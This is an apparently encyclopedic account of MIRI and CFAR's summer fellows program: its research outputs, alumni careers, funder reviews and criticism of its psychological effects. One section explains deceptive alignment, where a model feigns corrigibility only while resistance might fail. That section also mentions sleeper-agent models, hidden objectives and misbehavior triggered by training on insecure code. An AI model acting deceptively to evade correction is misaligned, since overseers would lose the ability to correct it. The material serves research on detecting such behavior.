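None of the four wrote about mesa-optimization under any recognizable name. Hubinger's post was about type theory, a branch of logic used in programming languages. Mikulik's was perhaps the closest, since it dealt with the worry that a prediction method that considers every possible program will give weight to some that contain agents with their own goals. An anonymous attendee did address a similar question, arguing in *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* (2018) that a program for sorting things into categories is very unlikely to develop parts with their own goals unless it has to model complicated interactions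 over time.

The group built on earlier discussions. The older term "optimization daemons" came from conversations about humans and evolution, and the authors hoped to replace it because they thought it made the problem sound too human. Most of the work on the paper probably happened after the program, since only four days of the program remained after the writing day and the paper appeared eleven months later. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code, dates the online folder for the paper's source files to February 2019, but the authors may have started writing elsewhere.

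*Risks from Learned Optimization* credits MIRI on its first page with supporting the research and thanks many people for feedback, including Demski and Linda Linsefors, who had also posted on the writing day, but that page does not mention the program. The forum version says that Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse contributed equally, and it lists Garrabrant separately. Mikulik introduced *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay based on a talk about the same work, by crediting the main ideas to all four equally.

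The program very probably brought at least Hubinger and Mikulik together on this question. No public evidence shows how much of the argument they had worked out by the time they left, or whether van Merwijk attended. Hubinger was already an intern at MIRI and might have come across the idea there anyway.

### From the paper to corrigibility

Hubinger returned to the program in 2019 and used the writing day for a follow-up, *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*. A corrigible AI helps its operators correct it, or at least does not interfere. A mechanistic understanding would explain what has to happen inside a model to make it corrigible.

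His reason for looking inside models follows from the paper. A deceptively aligned model would accept correction, as a corrigible one would, for as long as resistance might fail, so behavioral tests could not tell the two apart. He told Filan that training also selects models mainly by their behavior. If two models behave identically in training, whatever leads training to produce one rather than the other must involve their internal structure.

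Hubinger described three ways a model could come to act on exactly the objective its programmers chose. Training could write the whole objective into the model. The model could learn from its data what the programmers want and adopt that as its goal, which he called corrigible alignment. Or it could learn what they want and pursue it only as a means to something else, which is deception.

Hubinger borrowed an analogy from another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, in which God selects people for how well they follow the Bible. Jesus already has God's goals. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal doesn't care about the Bible but follows it because he knows that God is selecting people. Almost any goal could lead someone to behave like Pascal, so there are many more possible Pascals than Luthers. Hubinger took this as a reason to expect deception before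 looking more closely. But counting the possibilities is not enough to show that deception is likely, because training may produce some kinds of model much more readily than others.

MIRI recommended the post, which has 47 points and 26 comments. The post did not solve the problem. Hubinger later proposed a training method for inner alignment, but he told Filan that it still left many open problems.

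Experiments with language models since 2025 have made part of the paper's warning more concrete. Researchers found that models trained on a mixture with only 5 percent insecure computer code can look well aligned in standard tests but could still behave badly when a prompt resembled that code, such as a request for answers formatted as Python strings. This confirms that good test results may not carry over to other situations. The models were not necessarily mesa-optimizers, since a model can learn a bad habit without searching for ways to achieve a goal.

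## Alumni who joined MIRI and other safety groups

By the summer of 2016, three people from the first program had become MIRI researchers, one full-time and two part-time, according to MIRI's recap of that year's events. MIRI was a small employer with six research fellows in January 2017, so one full-time researcher made up a sixth of the team. The phrase "multiple new hires" in its call for applications may have suggested a larger number. CFAR had wanted at least 14 participants in 2015, and if about that many came, roughly one in five was working for MIRI within a year.

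MIRI did not name the three. The full-time researcher was almost certainly Garrabrant. One of the others was probably Benson-Tilsen, who worked with MIRI as a research associate.

### Three participants from 2015

Both men appear in the case studies that CFAR published in January 2017, along with a third participant from the same summer, Eric Bruylant.

Garrabrant was a graduate student in mathematics at UCLA and had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems. He had a year left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. After the program he committed to MIRI and finished his doctorate in five months. He said this was because the program had put him among people who got him excited about working at MIRI, and had encouraged him to "munchkin" (slang for getting what you want through clever use of the rules) and graduate at an odd time of year. At MIRI he led the work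 on logical induction, which Soares considered the institute's most important research result in five years.

Benson-Tilsen was also in graduate school and interested in AI safety before he came. He had assumed he would need several more years of education and qualifications before he could contribute to technical research. At the program he realized he didn't have to wait for permission. He later assisted with Garrabrant's research and helped prepare MIRI's papers.

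Bruylant joined Arbital rather than MIRI, as community architect. Arbital was a four-person startup building an online platform for discussing complex topics such as existential risk, an idea that had come from Yudkowsky. Bruylant heard about it from its cofounder Alexei Andreev while he was in the Bay Area for the program, and he got back in touch about a job in early 2016. He already had a strong interest in AI safety and ambitious plans before the program, and CFAR reported that he left with the skills and contacts to act on some of those plans. He described the attitude of people at CFAR as "the exact opposite of learned helplessness".

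All three already believed that AI safety mattered. The program seems to have changed how soon they acted on that belief and, in Bruylant's case, where. They also gave a lot of credit to the people they met. Benson-Tilsen said that several CFAR techniques had improved his research, but not that any of them had led him to start it.

A technique contributed more directly to an earlier MIRI hire. Benya Fallenstein had worked with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, but the thought of leaving her PhD program to join full-time felt unbearable for reasons she couldn't put into words. Shortly after a mainline CFAR workshop in July 2013, two years before the summer program began, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, partly using goal factoring. She worked out what bothered her, found that the problems were fixable, and took the job.

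CFAR picked these cases from alumni already doing relevant work, so they show how the program could change a career but can't be used to estimate how often it did.

### How much the program changed

CFAR asked its alumni to guess what they would have done otherwise. Garrabrant thought he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, but might have taken the postdoc instead. The half-year delay fits the dates, since he had expected to need twelve more months to finish his doctorate and took five.

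His answer describes two possible alternatives, and an estimate of the program's effect has to weigh both. Let q be the chance that he would have joined half a year later, and let Y be the number of years of work that MIRI would have lost if he had taken the postdoc. Then

expected gain in years = q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × Y

Garrabrant did not estimate either quantity, so the table uses invented numbers. It assumes that he would have either joined MIRI after a two-year postdoc, in which case MIRI would have lost about two and a half years of his work, or stayed in academia permanently, in which case it would have lost ten.

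| Chance that he would have joined anyway | Years lost if he took the postdoc | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0.5 years |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.9 years |
| 80% | 10 | 2.4 years |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.3 years |
| 60% | 10 | 4.3 years |

All of these rows are compatible with "most likely", yet the largest gain is more than eight times the smallest. Most of the variation comes from the less likely alternative, which he also knew least about. Someone choosing between two jobs can guess fairly well which one they would have taken, but would find it much harder to guess whether they would have changed their mind three years into the other one.

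MIRI paid CFAR $85,000 for the 2015 program, not counting expenses or its own staff's time. If the program's only benefit was an extra half year of Garrabrant's work, the fee comes to $170,000 per extra year of research, on top of his salary. If it added 2.4 years of his work, the fee comes to about $35,000 per year.

The part-time researchers could have mattered as much as he did. Suppose Benson-Tilsen would have started research for MIRI three years later without the program, and he worked half-time during those years. MIRI would have gained a year and a half of work, three times the gain in the first row of the table. But graduate students who are interested in a subject often start working on it anyway, and one encouraging conversation somewhere else might have had the same effect as the program.

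Two MIRI researchers who had attended CFAR's ordinary workshops estimated how much CFAR had affected their chances of joining MIRI. Patrick LaVictoire thought that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30 percent to about 60 percent, though he warned that he was probably not well calibrated on such questions. By his estimate, half of the people in his position who joined MIRI would have done so without CFAR. Taylor thought she would probably have joined anyway, but later, and put the chance that she would not have at between 10 and 50 percent. Her default plan had been to do machine learning research at Google, which she hoped would have some effect on AI safety. The field therefore gained less from her change of plan than MIRI did.

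One hire can also lead to others. Soares said that MIRI hired him as a researcher in 2014 because Fallenstein had asked after him, and that he would otherwise have taken at least a couple more years to get involved. He was running MIRI by May 2015, two months before the first summer program. If so, the workshop that helped Fallenstein decide deserves some credit for everything Soares did in those years, but so do the people who introduced her and Soares to MIRI. Treating the whole result as the counterfactual effect of each would count it several times.

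Another weakness of all these guesses is that people made them after the event, in reply to an organization they liked, about how their lives would otherwise have gone. A person who is happy with a decision may exaggerate how close they came to not making it, or may come to think it was inevitable.

### Hubinger's route from MIRI to Anthropic

Hubinger has the best-documented career of anyone who attended the later editions. He told the Future of Life Institute that he ran the effective altruism club as an undergraduate at Harvey Mudd College and went to an effective altruism conference to learn how to use his career well. He met people from MIRI there, and they invited him to do a programming internship. He attended the 2018 program during that internship.

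Most of Hubinger's recruitment happened before the program began. He had already decided that he wanted his work to do as much good as possible, and MIRI had found him and given him a summer job. The program gave him a research problem and people to work on it with. He said that the resulting paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, gave him the chance to talk and work with Paul Christiano, who invited him to apply for an internship at OpenAI. He did theoretical research there after graduating and then returned to MIRI.

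Hubinger later moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and his LessWrong profile gives his position as Head of Alignment Stress-Testing. His biography on the site of MATS, another training program for alignment researchers, contrasts the "very theoretical" paper of 2019 with his later, "very empirical" work on sleeper agents, which are language models trained to deceive in a way that survives safety training. In 2025 he posted research on auditing language models for hidden objectives. Both subjects are close to the question his group took up in 2018.

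By September 2026, Hubinger was Anthropic's alignment science lead, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing AI labs of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet. The program had set out to supply researchers to MIRI, a small mathematical institute, but it also helped train a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies.

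It is unclear how much of this was due to the program, since Hubinger would have been at MIRI that summer anyway. But he describes the paper as the turning point, so the program probably influenced what he worked on more than whether he entered the field.

### Other people from 2018 and 2019

The lists of writing-day posts are the closest thing to a public attendance record. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* shows that Hubinger, Skalse, Mikulik, Linda Linsefors and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel attended that year. Pace's 2019 list includes Wentworth, Kokotajlo, Hjalmar Wijk, Lukas Finnveden and Adele Lopez. The lists do not record anyone's later jobs, and they include both newcomers and people who already worked in the field. Filan, for example, posted in 2018 but was already a researcher at CHAI.

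Several of the others, including Linsefors, were also committed to AI safety before the program or had other ways into the field. In late August 2018, six weeks after the program, MIRI's research interns met those from CHAI for a weekend workshop on the foundations of AI safety. CHAI (2018) listed Linsefors and Hubinger among the seven participants from MIRI. This suggests that Linsefors was an intern too, although MIRI had only six interns that summer, so at least one of the seven must have had some other connection with it. Another of the seven, Alex Mennen, had also posted on the writing day.

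The program's effect is harder to judge for participants who were also MIRI interns. They spent ten weeks at MIRI, and the program took up about two and a half of them. If an intern later became an alignment researcher, the other seven and a half weeks could easily have mattered more, and MIRI had already selected that person for the internship.

Two of the 2019 participants, Finnveden and Vojta Kovarik, had already worked together at AI Safety Camp on a project about debate, a proposed way to get useful and honest answers from AI systems by having them argue against each other. The summer program was at least their second step into the field, but it could still have been valuable, because someone who has done one short project may still be deciding whether to continue.

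A list of well-known alumni's careers would have the same fault as CFAR's case studies. Learning what usually happened to participants would require a survey of everyone who attended in a given year, including those who wrote only one post. The last two years had about 30 participants each, so the survey would not have been large.

MIRI hired people in 2018 but did not credit the summer program. In its September update, it announced two new researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, both software engineers. Weinstein-Raun had attended one of the invitation-only workshops for strong engineers that MIRI ran with CFAR, which MIRI said eventually led to his joining. MIRI described those workshops as very useful for getting to know potential hires, but reported good research and collaborations from the summer program. By then it needed more engineers, and a program for people who liked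 mathematics was no longer the obvious place to find them.

### What a MIRI hire was worth

When Open Philanthropy looked at the program as an outside funder in 2016, it asked separately whether the program had found researchers for MIRI and how much good those researchers would do there. The organizers tended to treat these as one question.

In explaining its grant to CFAR, Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management was below the standard it expected and that the organization had made only limited improvements in two years, with the 2015 summer program as a possible exception. Open Philanthropy understood the program to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". It based this impression on conversations with Salamon and other contacts in the effective altruism community, so the impression was not fully independent of the organizers.

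When Open Philanthropy decided to make the grant, it found the value of extra MIRI researchers hard to judge and guessed that it might be quite high. By the time it published its explanation, it had finished a separate review of MIRI's research and had a "substantially lower" estimate, although it was still quite unsure. The value of a hire depends on both the time gained and how useful each year of that person's work is. Open Philanthropy had become more doubtful about the usefulness of the work but did not revise its view of the recruiting.

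For Open Philanthropy's review, MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered especially good, all from agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors read each of the four written papers, and eight academics supplied outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

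Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors compared all five results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The leading companies now build their most capable systems with deep learning, so this objection is even more serious than it was in 2016.

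The review was also largely an assessment of Garrabrant, the summer program's main hire. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff because it wanted to know whether the next researcher MIRI hired would make valuable contributions. Garrabrant was the first author of two of the four papers, and the unpublished fifth result was logical induction. The two papers that stood out from the general verdict were by other people. A reviewer found one technically impressive, and opinions of the other were very mixed.

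However, the reviewers had the least opportunity to judge his best work, logical induction. While Open Philanthropy was commissioning the outside reviews, MIRI had asked it to keep the result confidential, and nobody had written it up yet. Dewey and one of the advisors, Christiano, heard it presented in person and wrote reviews. MIRI thought the result was more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain until it could read a finished paper.

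MIRI had a more general reply, which it made before the reviews came in. It predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would be so whether or not the research had gone well. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews tell us little. Suppose that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that MIRI has made substantial progress and that it has not, and that hurried reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second. After unimpressed reviews, the chance of substantial progress is

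(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

which is hardly lower than before. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction and said that it had seen no compelling alternative way to judge MIRI's progress, beyond the long conversations it was already having. The reply is also less effective against the doubts about relevance. Dewey had not been hurried, and had talked with MIRI's staff many times.

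The advisors disagreed, and some thought that versions of MIRI's research could be very valuable if done well. Christiano had thought about the relevant problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic, which Open Philanthropy took as a possible sign that he understood something the others had missed. That inference is reasonable, although people who have spent years on a problem may also overrate it.

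Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because it had doubts about the research. One reason it still gave money was that MIRI might increase the number and variety of technical people working on AI risk, mostly without drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI laboratories. Someone who accepts this reason can value the summer program while thinking little of agent foundations, because alumni may move on to other work. Hubinger is the clearest example, since the reviewers' doubts about logical uncertainty don't affect the value of his experiments with language models.

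Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that there was a strong chance it would renew the grant the next year, but that after two years it would want a better case for the research or some other new benefit. In 2018 it gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends that would let a few highly skilled people spend three to six months retraining for alignment work. Shlegeris chose the recipients and had made two awards by September. This grant was meant to bring people into the field, so it does not show that Open Philanthropy's opinion of agent foundations had improved.

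In the same update, MIRI announced two larger contributions, a $1.02 million gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and a recommended grant of $489,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The grant was chiefly for making MIRI more efficient and its staff more productive. Nick Beckstead, who recommended it, had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI two years earlier.

### Education or recruitment

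The organizers' stated aims for the program varied from year to year. In 2016 MIRI said that earlier programs had proved useful for "identifying future MIRI hires" but that the main aim was to develop skills and teach its research. In 2018 it listed the program among its efforts toward "our hiring goals" and the more general aim of increasing the number of people who did alignment research. On its page for the 2019 program, CFAR said the intent was to improve four skills in participants.

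Duncan Sabien, who had helped run CFAR during most of these years, gave a blunter account in October 2021, in reply to a LessWrong reader who had asked whether CFAR was a funnel into MIRI. He answered that from 2015 to 2018 it mostly was not, judging by its total effort, its programs and what it taught. But he named the summer program as one of the specific programs that CFAR did run to "funnel promising people toward MIRI". CFAR's staff also watched for suitable people at their regular workshops.

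Sabien dated the larger change to 2018, when some CFAR staff who were strongly interested in finding people for MIRI's projects started AIRCS. CFAR (2019) described those workshops as a way to "recruit and train" programmers for alignment research and said they took about a third of its staff time. Another reader guessed in 2021 that CFAR had become 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. She later wrote that in practice she had mostly been trying to help MIRI recruit, and less to develop an art of rationality.

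Sabien's account is credible because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the program served as recruitment. It also fits MIRI and CFAR's reasons for starting the program.

The schedule suggests that the program was meant to teach participants, not only to recruit them. In 2016 they spent four of twelve working days at a CFAR retreat, which is a lot of time if the only aim was to see how they did research. Most participants never worked for MIRI, and the 2019 applicants could also agree to have their names passed to other organizations. CFAR's staff seem not to have sharply separated teaching from recruiting. When they invited questions in December 2019, the suggested topics in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* included why CFAR did so much "recruiting/education" for alignment research, as if it were one activity. Salamon added during the session that CFAR wanted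 to educate people who would go on to produce knowledge they would not have produced otherwise, so finding people who were already going to succeed would not meet that goal.

Recruiting staff and teaching alignment research can still conflict. A MIRI researcher with one free afternoon might have to choose between meeting an accomplished mathematician who is close to accepting a job and an undergraduate who would learn far more from the conversation but has two years of college left. The researcher would choose the mathematician if the aim were to recruit, but probably the undergraduate if it were to teach. Similarly, a participant who took what they had learned to OpenAI would be a success for a school of alignment research but a loss for an institute that was short of staff.

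The program also had a possible conflict of interest. Its teachers encouraged participants to question arguments, including those about which AI safety problems matter most, and MIRI stood to gain if participants chose the problems it worked on. Inviting Filan and Christiano to present other views reduced this risk, as did telling readers of the 2016 call for applications that MIRI might be looking for colleagues.

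## Criticism of the long residential format

Anna Salamon, one of the program's organizers, made the most serious criticism of its length. In CFAR's public question session in December 2019, four months after the last edition, she said that the program had had "some great impacts" through the research staff it produced, and that "most of our least stable people" had also come out of it.

Her answer was mostly about CFAR's staff. Around 2013 she had expected many of them to become more capable at CFAR and then leave, and she had been happy with that. By 2019 she believed that spending too much of the year at workshops was hard on people and could harm them, which she had not foreseen. She still thought four-day stays were often helpful, but gave the summer program, which lasted two to three weeks, as an example of one that might be too long for participants.

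### Why two weeks might be worse than four days

Salamon's explanation, spelled out, has four steps:

1. Participants change their mental habits quickly, because they practice new techniques every day and have left their usual routines behind.
2. Some of the new habits are bad for them. Someone who learns to question every feeling of reluctance, for example, might talk themselves out of a sensible fear.
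3. At home, ordinary work would soon expose the bad habits, and people would drop them.
4. At a residential program there is little ordinary work, so the bad habits stay and people build on them.

She compared this to changing a program's code without running the usual checks for damage.

The argument holds only if it matters how many untested habits a person has at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a participant picks up two new habits a day and one in ten is harmful. Four days would produce 8 new habits, of which 0.8 are harmful on average, and 16 days would produce 32, of which 3.2 are harmful. But four separate four-day workshops would also produce 3.2 harmful habits. Having more untested habits at once may well matter, since 8 habits can interact in 28 pairs and 32 habits in 496. A bad habit from the first week could also influence which ideas a person accepts in the second.

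Participants also had some work to do. The program included several days of research, although *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) called it "an extended retreat". But this research was a slow test of new habits. A mathematician can quickly find out that a proof is wrong, but most participants probably didn't get as far as a proof in a few days.

Salamon later cited repair work at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, as an example of the kind of work she had in mind. People there experiment with their identities and with drugs, but many also have to repair complicated electronic art without spare parts. The repair either works or it doesn't, so people soon notice if they have stopped thinking clearly.

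### Selection or format

Salamon did not say how many unstable people she meant. "Our" could have meant CFAR's staff, MIRI's staff, or alumni in general, and "least stable" could have meant mental illness or something much milder. One reader asked what concrete negative effects she had seen.

Even if her impression was right, the length of the program may not have been the cause. The program attracted people willing to give up part of their summer because they thought AI might kill everyone. They may have been more anxious than the average workshop participant, or had fewer commitments to keep them steady.

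An invented example shows how the same figures could arise either way. Suppose CFAR's staff know 240 alumni equally well, 120 who attended only a four-day workshop and 120 who attended the summer program. (Five summers with 24 participants each, the most CFAR planned for in 2018, would make 120.) Ten of the 240 later become unstable, eight of them from the summer program.

| | If the format is the cause | If selection is the cause |
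|---|---|---|
| Summer participants who would have become unstable anyway | 2 | 8 |
| Summer participants whom the long stay made unstable | 6 | 0 |
| Workshop participants who became unstable | 2 | 2 |
| Share of unstable people who came from the summer program | 80% | 80% |

In both cases "most of our least stable people" came out of the summer program, but a shorter program would have spared six people in the first case and nobody in the second.

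The remark could be true even if the summer program carried no extra risk of either kind. If 80 percent of the people Salamon knew well had attended it, we would expect about 80 percent of the least stable people she knew to have attended, and about 80 percent of the most stable.

To separate these explanations, the organizers would have needed to ask participants about their mental health before the program and again some months later. They would also have needed to ask the same questions of similar people who didn't attend, ideally borderline applicants rejected at random. It would have helped to know when problems began, and whether they were more common after the three-week program in 2015 than after the shorter editions. Even then, the numbers might have been too small. If the format made no difference in the example above, chance would split ten cases eight to two or more unevenly about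 one time in ten.

Salamon said in 2025 that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during an event or shortly afterwards. One of the two had taken cannabis at the event, which another participant had supplied without the staff's knowledge. She also knew of one episode in someone who was due to attend but had not yet come.

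That is about one known case per 900 participants. Salamon did not say how many people were in the second group or how long they had waited, so the two rates can't be compared. She also didn't say whether either case came from the summer program. That program had roughly 110 participants over its five years, assuming that every place in 2017 and 2018 was taken and that 14 people came in 2015. Even if they had faced ten times the average risk, there would have been almost a 30 percent chance of no cases. Her count can't show that the long format was safe, and it leaves out less severe problems, which may be what she had in mind in 2019.

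### The dispute over harm at MIRI and CFAR

A larger argument began in October 2021, when Taylor, who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Writing partly from her own experience, she argued that life around the two organizations had contributed to serious psychological harm. She mentioned several psychiatric hospitalizations in their immediate social circle, but acknowledged that some of those hospitalized had worked for neither organization, which made it hard to say who was responsible.

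Taylor blamed fear, secrecy and a sense of special responsibility. In 2017, MIRI's and CFAR's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. By her account, MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when such AI would arrive, because they thought discussing it would bring the danger closer. She was not surprised that someone who had spent a year considering whether a blog post could destroy the world might begin to fear their own thoughts.

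She also described "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix mental obstacles. Senior people debugged junior ones, but rarely the reverse. She thought most of the techniques were fine, though, and did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia.

A former colleague at MIRI agreed that serious mental health problems were more common around the two organizations than elsewhere. The colleague remembered less secrecy than Taylor did, and thought MIRI's leaders had pressed their views on AI because they sincerely believed them. The colleague thought that any harm was unintended, but that several of the breakdowns seemed to involve scrupulosity (an excessive fear of doing wrong) and that the organizations needed to change the incentives that encouraged it.

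Other readers asked what rate of illness to expect in such a group. In a meta-analysis of studies of PhD students, 24 percent had clinically significant symptoms of depression. The questionnaires in such studies identify about twice as many cases as clinical interviews do, so the real figure may be nearer 12 percent. At that rate, about 13 of the summer program's roughly 110 participants would have been depressed even if the program had no effect. This comparison provides little information about psychosis, which is much rarer.

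Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, offered a different explanation in a comment on Taylor's essay. He thought that most of the people who became ill had been involved with separate groups that recruited from the same social network. After talking to someone he had held partly responsible, he added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related cases around 2017 in one part of that network, but still disagreed about the cause. Taylor replied that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), noting that readers seemed to think his comment had discredited her. Her original essay's score had fallen from over 200 to 61, while his comment's had reached 382.

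A pseudonymous commenter also replied to the essay, writing that junior staff at CFAR could hardly avoid being debugged by their leaders, and that this and compulsory circling made it hard to keep one's mind private. Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR full-time from October 2015 to October 2018, called the account "a mix of surprising and believable". He said he could think of nobody who had worked closely with him there and had a psychotic break, and that his friendships outside CFAR had grown stronger in those years. He also said he had been involved in very few debugging sessions with junior staff, all at their request.

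But Sabien recognized the complaint about circling. The staff had built enough trust to discuss very personal subjects, and then CFAR added several new employees and expected everyone to be as open as before. He stayed away for several months, until CFAR told him that attending was part of his job. Another person who worked there from 2016 to 2020 said the commenter's description did not match their experience at all.

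Salamon accepted part of the criticism. By her count, CFAR had more or less obliged three or more of its people to go through a great deal of debugging because of the jobs they held. She called this predictably harmful and said the ethical rules for therapists had long included warnings against such arrangements. She thought it had happened more in CFAR's early years, when the organization was less structured and more centered on her.

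These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CFAR had only about ten staff at a time, its arrangements kept changing, and a senior employee could easily miss what a junior one found oppressive. Sabien made a similar point when he objected to treating "MIRI/CFAR" as one thing. He thought a hundred hours with some of CFAR's leaders would harm nobody, but the same time with others, including Salamon, could affect people strongly enough that he would want support available to them.

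### What applies to the summer program

Most of this dispute was about people who had spent months or years working at MIRI or CFAR, or living among those who did. Summer participants did not work under MIRI's secrecy rules or depend on CFAR for a salary, though the 2018 interns were closer to that position. Taylor came closest to mentioning the program when she remarked that one person who later had a severe crisis had attended several CFAR events, including "a relatively exclusive AI-focused one". She did not name that event, and CFAR ran more than one of that kind.

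Some of the same conditions did exist at the program. In 2025, when Sabien warned people against CFAR's new workshops, he said he thought any such event left participants vulnerable because they spend days examining their problems, goals and values, cut off from their normal lives, with instructors who clearly have higher status. Participants in the summer program did this for longer than anyone at a mainline workshop.

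Some participants were also hoping for a job. Salamon has said that CFAR was wrong to use circling as it did at AIRCS, the shorter workshops for programmers, because some participants were there to get hired. In her view, people can be seriously harmed if they open up about themselves while trying to please someone with power over them. A former staff member recalled that circling took up about a quarter of those workshops, and that staff would spend days in personal conversations with someone and then quickly decide in a meeting to reject that person. The staff member thought they had handled this well overall and knew of no participant they had mistreated.

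The summer program also brought potential job applicants together with potential employers. It is unclear how much circling the program included, but instructors in the CFAR classes asked participants to talk about their motives and fears, and MIRI's researchers were often nearby.

The subject of the program was frightening too. Salamon has described leading many people through internal double crux about existential risk, and said they often reacted strongly when they really felt that everyone might die. Someone who has that experience at an evening class can go home to a friend who thinks the danger is exaggerated, but almost everyone in the Bodega Bay house took the danger seriously.

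### Deference

Another criticism is that participants got used to letting other people do their thinking. Benson-Tilsen, a 2015 participant, described the general problem in *Dangers of deference* (2022). Someone who adopts a conclusion without the reasons behind it won't know how to revise it when new evidence comes in. They also have less reason to look for evidence, because they are going to defer anyway. Benson-Tilsen accepted that deferring often makes sense, since other people know more than we do about most things.

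In a group, deference can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an instructor has evidence that is three times as likely if some claim about AI is true as if it is false. A newcomer who starts at 50 percent should move to 75 percent after hearing it. Now suppose three other people in the house believe the claim only because the instructor does. If the newcomer treats all four opinions as independent evidence, the odds become

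3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1

which is almost 99 percent, even though nobody has added anything to the instructor's original evidence. Over two weeks in the same house, a participant would have many chances to make this mistake.

*Dangers of deference* does not mention CFAR, but Benson-Tilsen linked to it in a 2025 comment on CFAR's new workshops. He wrote that CFAR's earlier events had often been very helpful to people, including him, but had also quite often damaged their thinking, for reasons related to the group. In his view, CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not done nearly enough to let newcomers help shape the group's view of the world. He has also recalled telling dozens of newcomers to AI risk, between about 2016 and 2019, to stop trying so hard to defer. Those years overlap with four of the five summer programs, so deference was evidently common among the kind of people who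 attended.

Salamon now agrees with much of this. She has written that workshop guests could get used to "deferring to us about what weird things to do with their minds", and that this might make some of them more likely to follow the leaders of "more obviously unhealthy cults" later. She added that she was speaking from experience. She thought the danger was greater when people deferred for long periods and the promised benefit was distant and vague, such as helping with AI risk.

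That description fits the summer program better than a mainline workshop. All teaching requires some trust, but a beginner at the piano who practices scales because the teacher says so can hear within a few weeks whether it is working. A participant who practices introspection to reduce the risk from AI may not learn for decades whether it helped, and if the stakes are the survival of humanity, almost any discomfort can seem worthwhile. The participant therefore has no natural point to decide that the teacher was wrong.

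Salamon has also described how she used to cause people to defer to her. In conversation she would hide her own opinion, listen to the other person's view, and bring up evidence against it, then do the same with whatever view they formed next. Eventually many people deferred to her, which she says was partly what she wanted. Sabien, however, recalled repeatedly seeing her try hard to stop people from giving her opinions too much weight, and thought they deferred of their own accord.

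One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay argued that deferring to others saves a lot of time and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they defer to mainstream thinkers. This policy is reasonable for most subjects, but it would have given a summer participant little reason to defer to MIRI, whose views on AI were far from mainstream.

The organizers took some precautions, such as inviting applicants in 2019 to criticize claims by MIRI's researchers. Such exercises probably helped with technical claims, but would have done less for someone unsure whether to keep following an instructor's advice about their own mind.

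### How CFAR has responded

CFAR stopped running most of its workshops in 2020 and started again in 2025, with events of four and a half days for about 25 people. Salamon wrote that she could no longer bring herself to run the earlier kind of workshop. By her account, she had been constantly frightened about AI risk and had taken too narrow an interest in the people who came. She wrote that both CFAR and many participants had wanted CFAR to do something to the participants that would make them more useful.

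Several of the changes are relevant to the summer program's problems. Instructors now work for CFAR only part-time and spend most of the year doing other things, in line with Salamon's 2019 theory. The second half of each workshop is meant to help guests fit the new skills into their everyday lives. CFAR no longer presents attendance as a way to help with AI risk, and it tells people to continue only if they can see benefits fairly soon. It also advises anyone with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to speak to a psychiatrist first.

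Salamon thinks CFAR has probably stopped exerting the wrong kind of power over guests. She bases this on what she saw at a November 2025 workshop and a very small trial before it. She is less sure about deference, which she still lists as a problem to solve. Benson-Tilsen remained mostly pessimistic because CFAR had tried several fixes and none had addressed the underlying problem.

Sabien went further, saying that some CFAR staff had agendas, often undisclosed, and had sometimes put participants' interests second or lower. Salamon denied this. She said that she and her colleagues had felt a duty of care throughout, and that she had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. Sabien felt unable to give details, and a reader pointed out that CFAR could hardly respond without them.

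Sabien also estimated that more than 95 percent of participants in CFAR's workshops in general had not been affected. If the same was true of the summer program, at most five or six of its roughly 110 participants would have been affected.

### The case for the format

Many people who attended CFAR's events say they benefited for years. Salamon reports that long afterwards a large share were still glad they had come, and that alumni made lasting friends, started businesses and changed habits they had disliked. One participant, who later volunteered and then worked for CFAR, said the workshops had given them confidence that they could keep solving their own problems.

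The longitudinal study of mainline workshops found similar benefits on average, but it could easily have missed harm to a few people. If 5 percent of participants had become less happy by one standard deviation, the average would have fallen by only 0.05 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gain in happiness the study reported.

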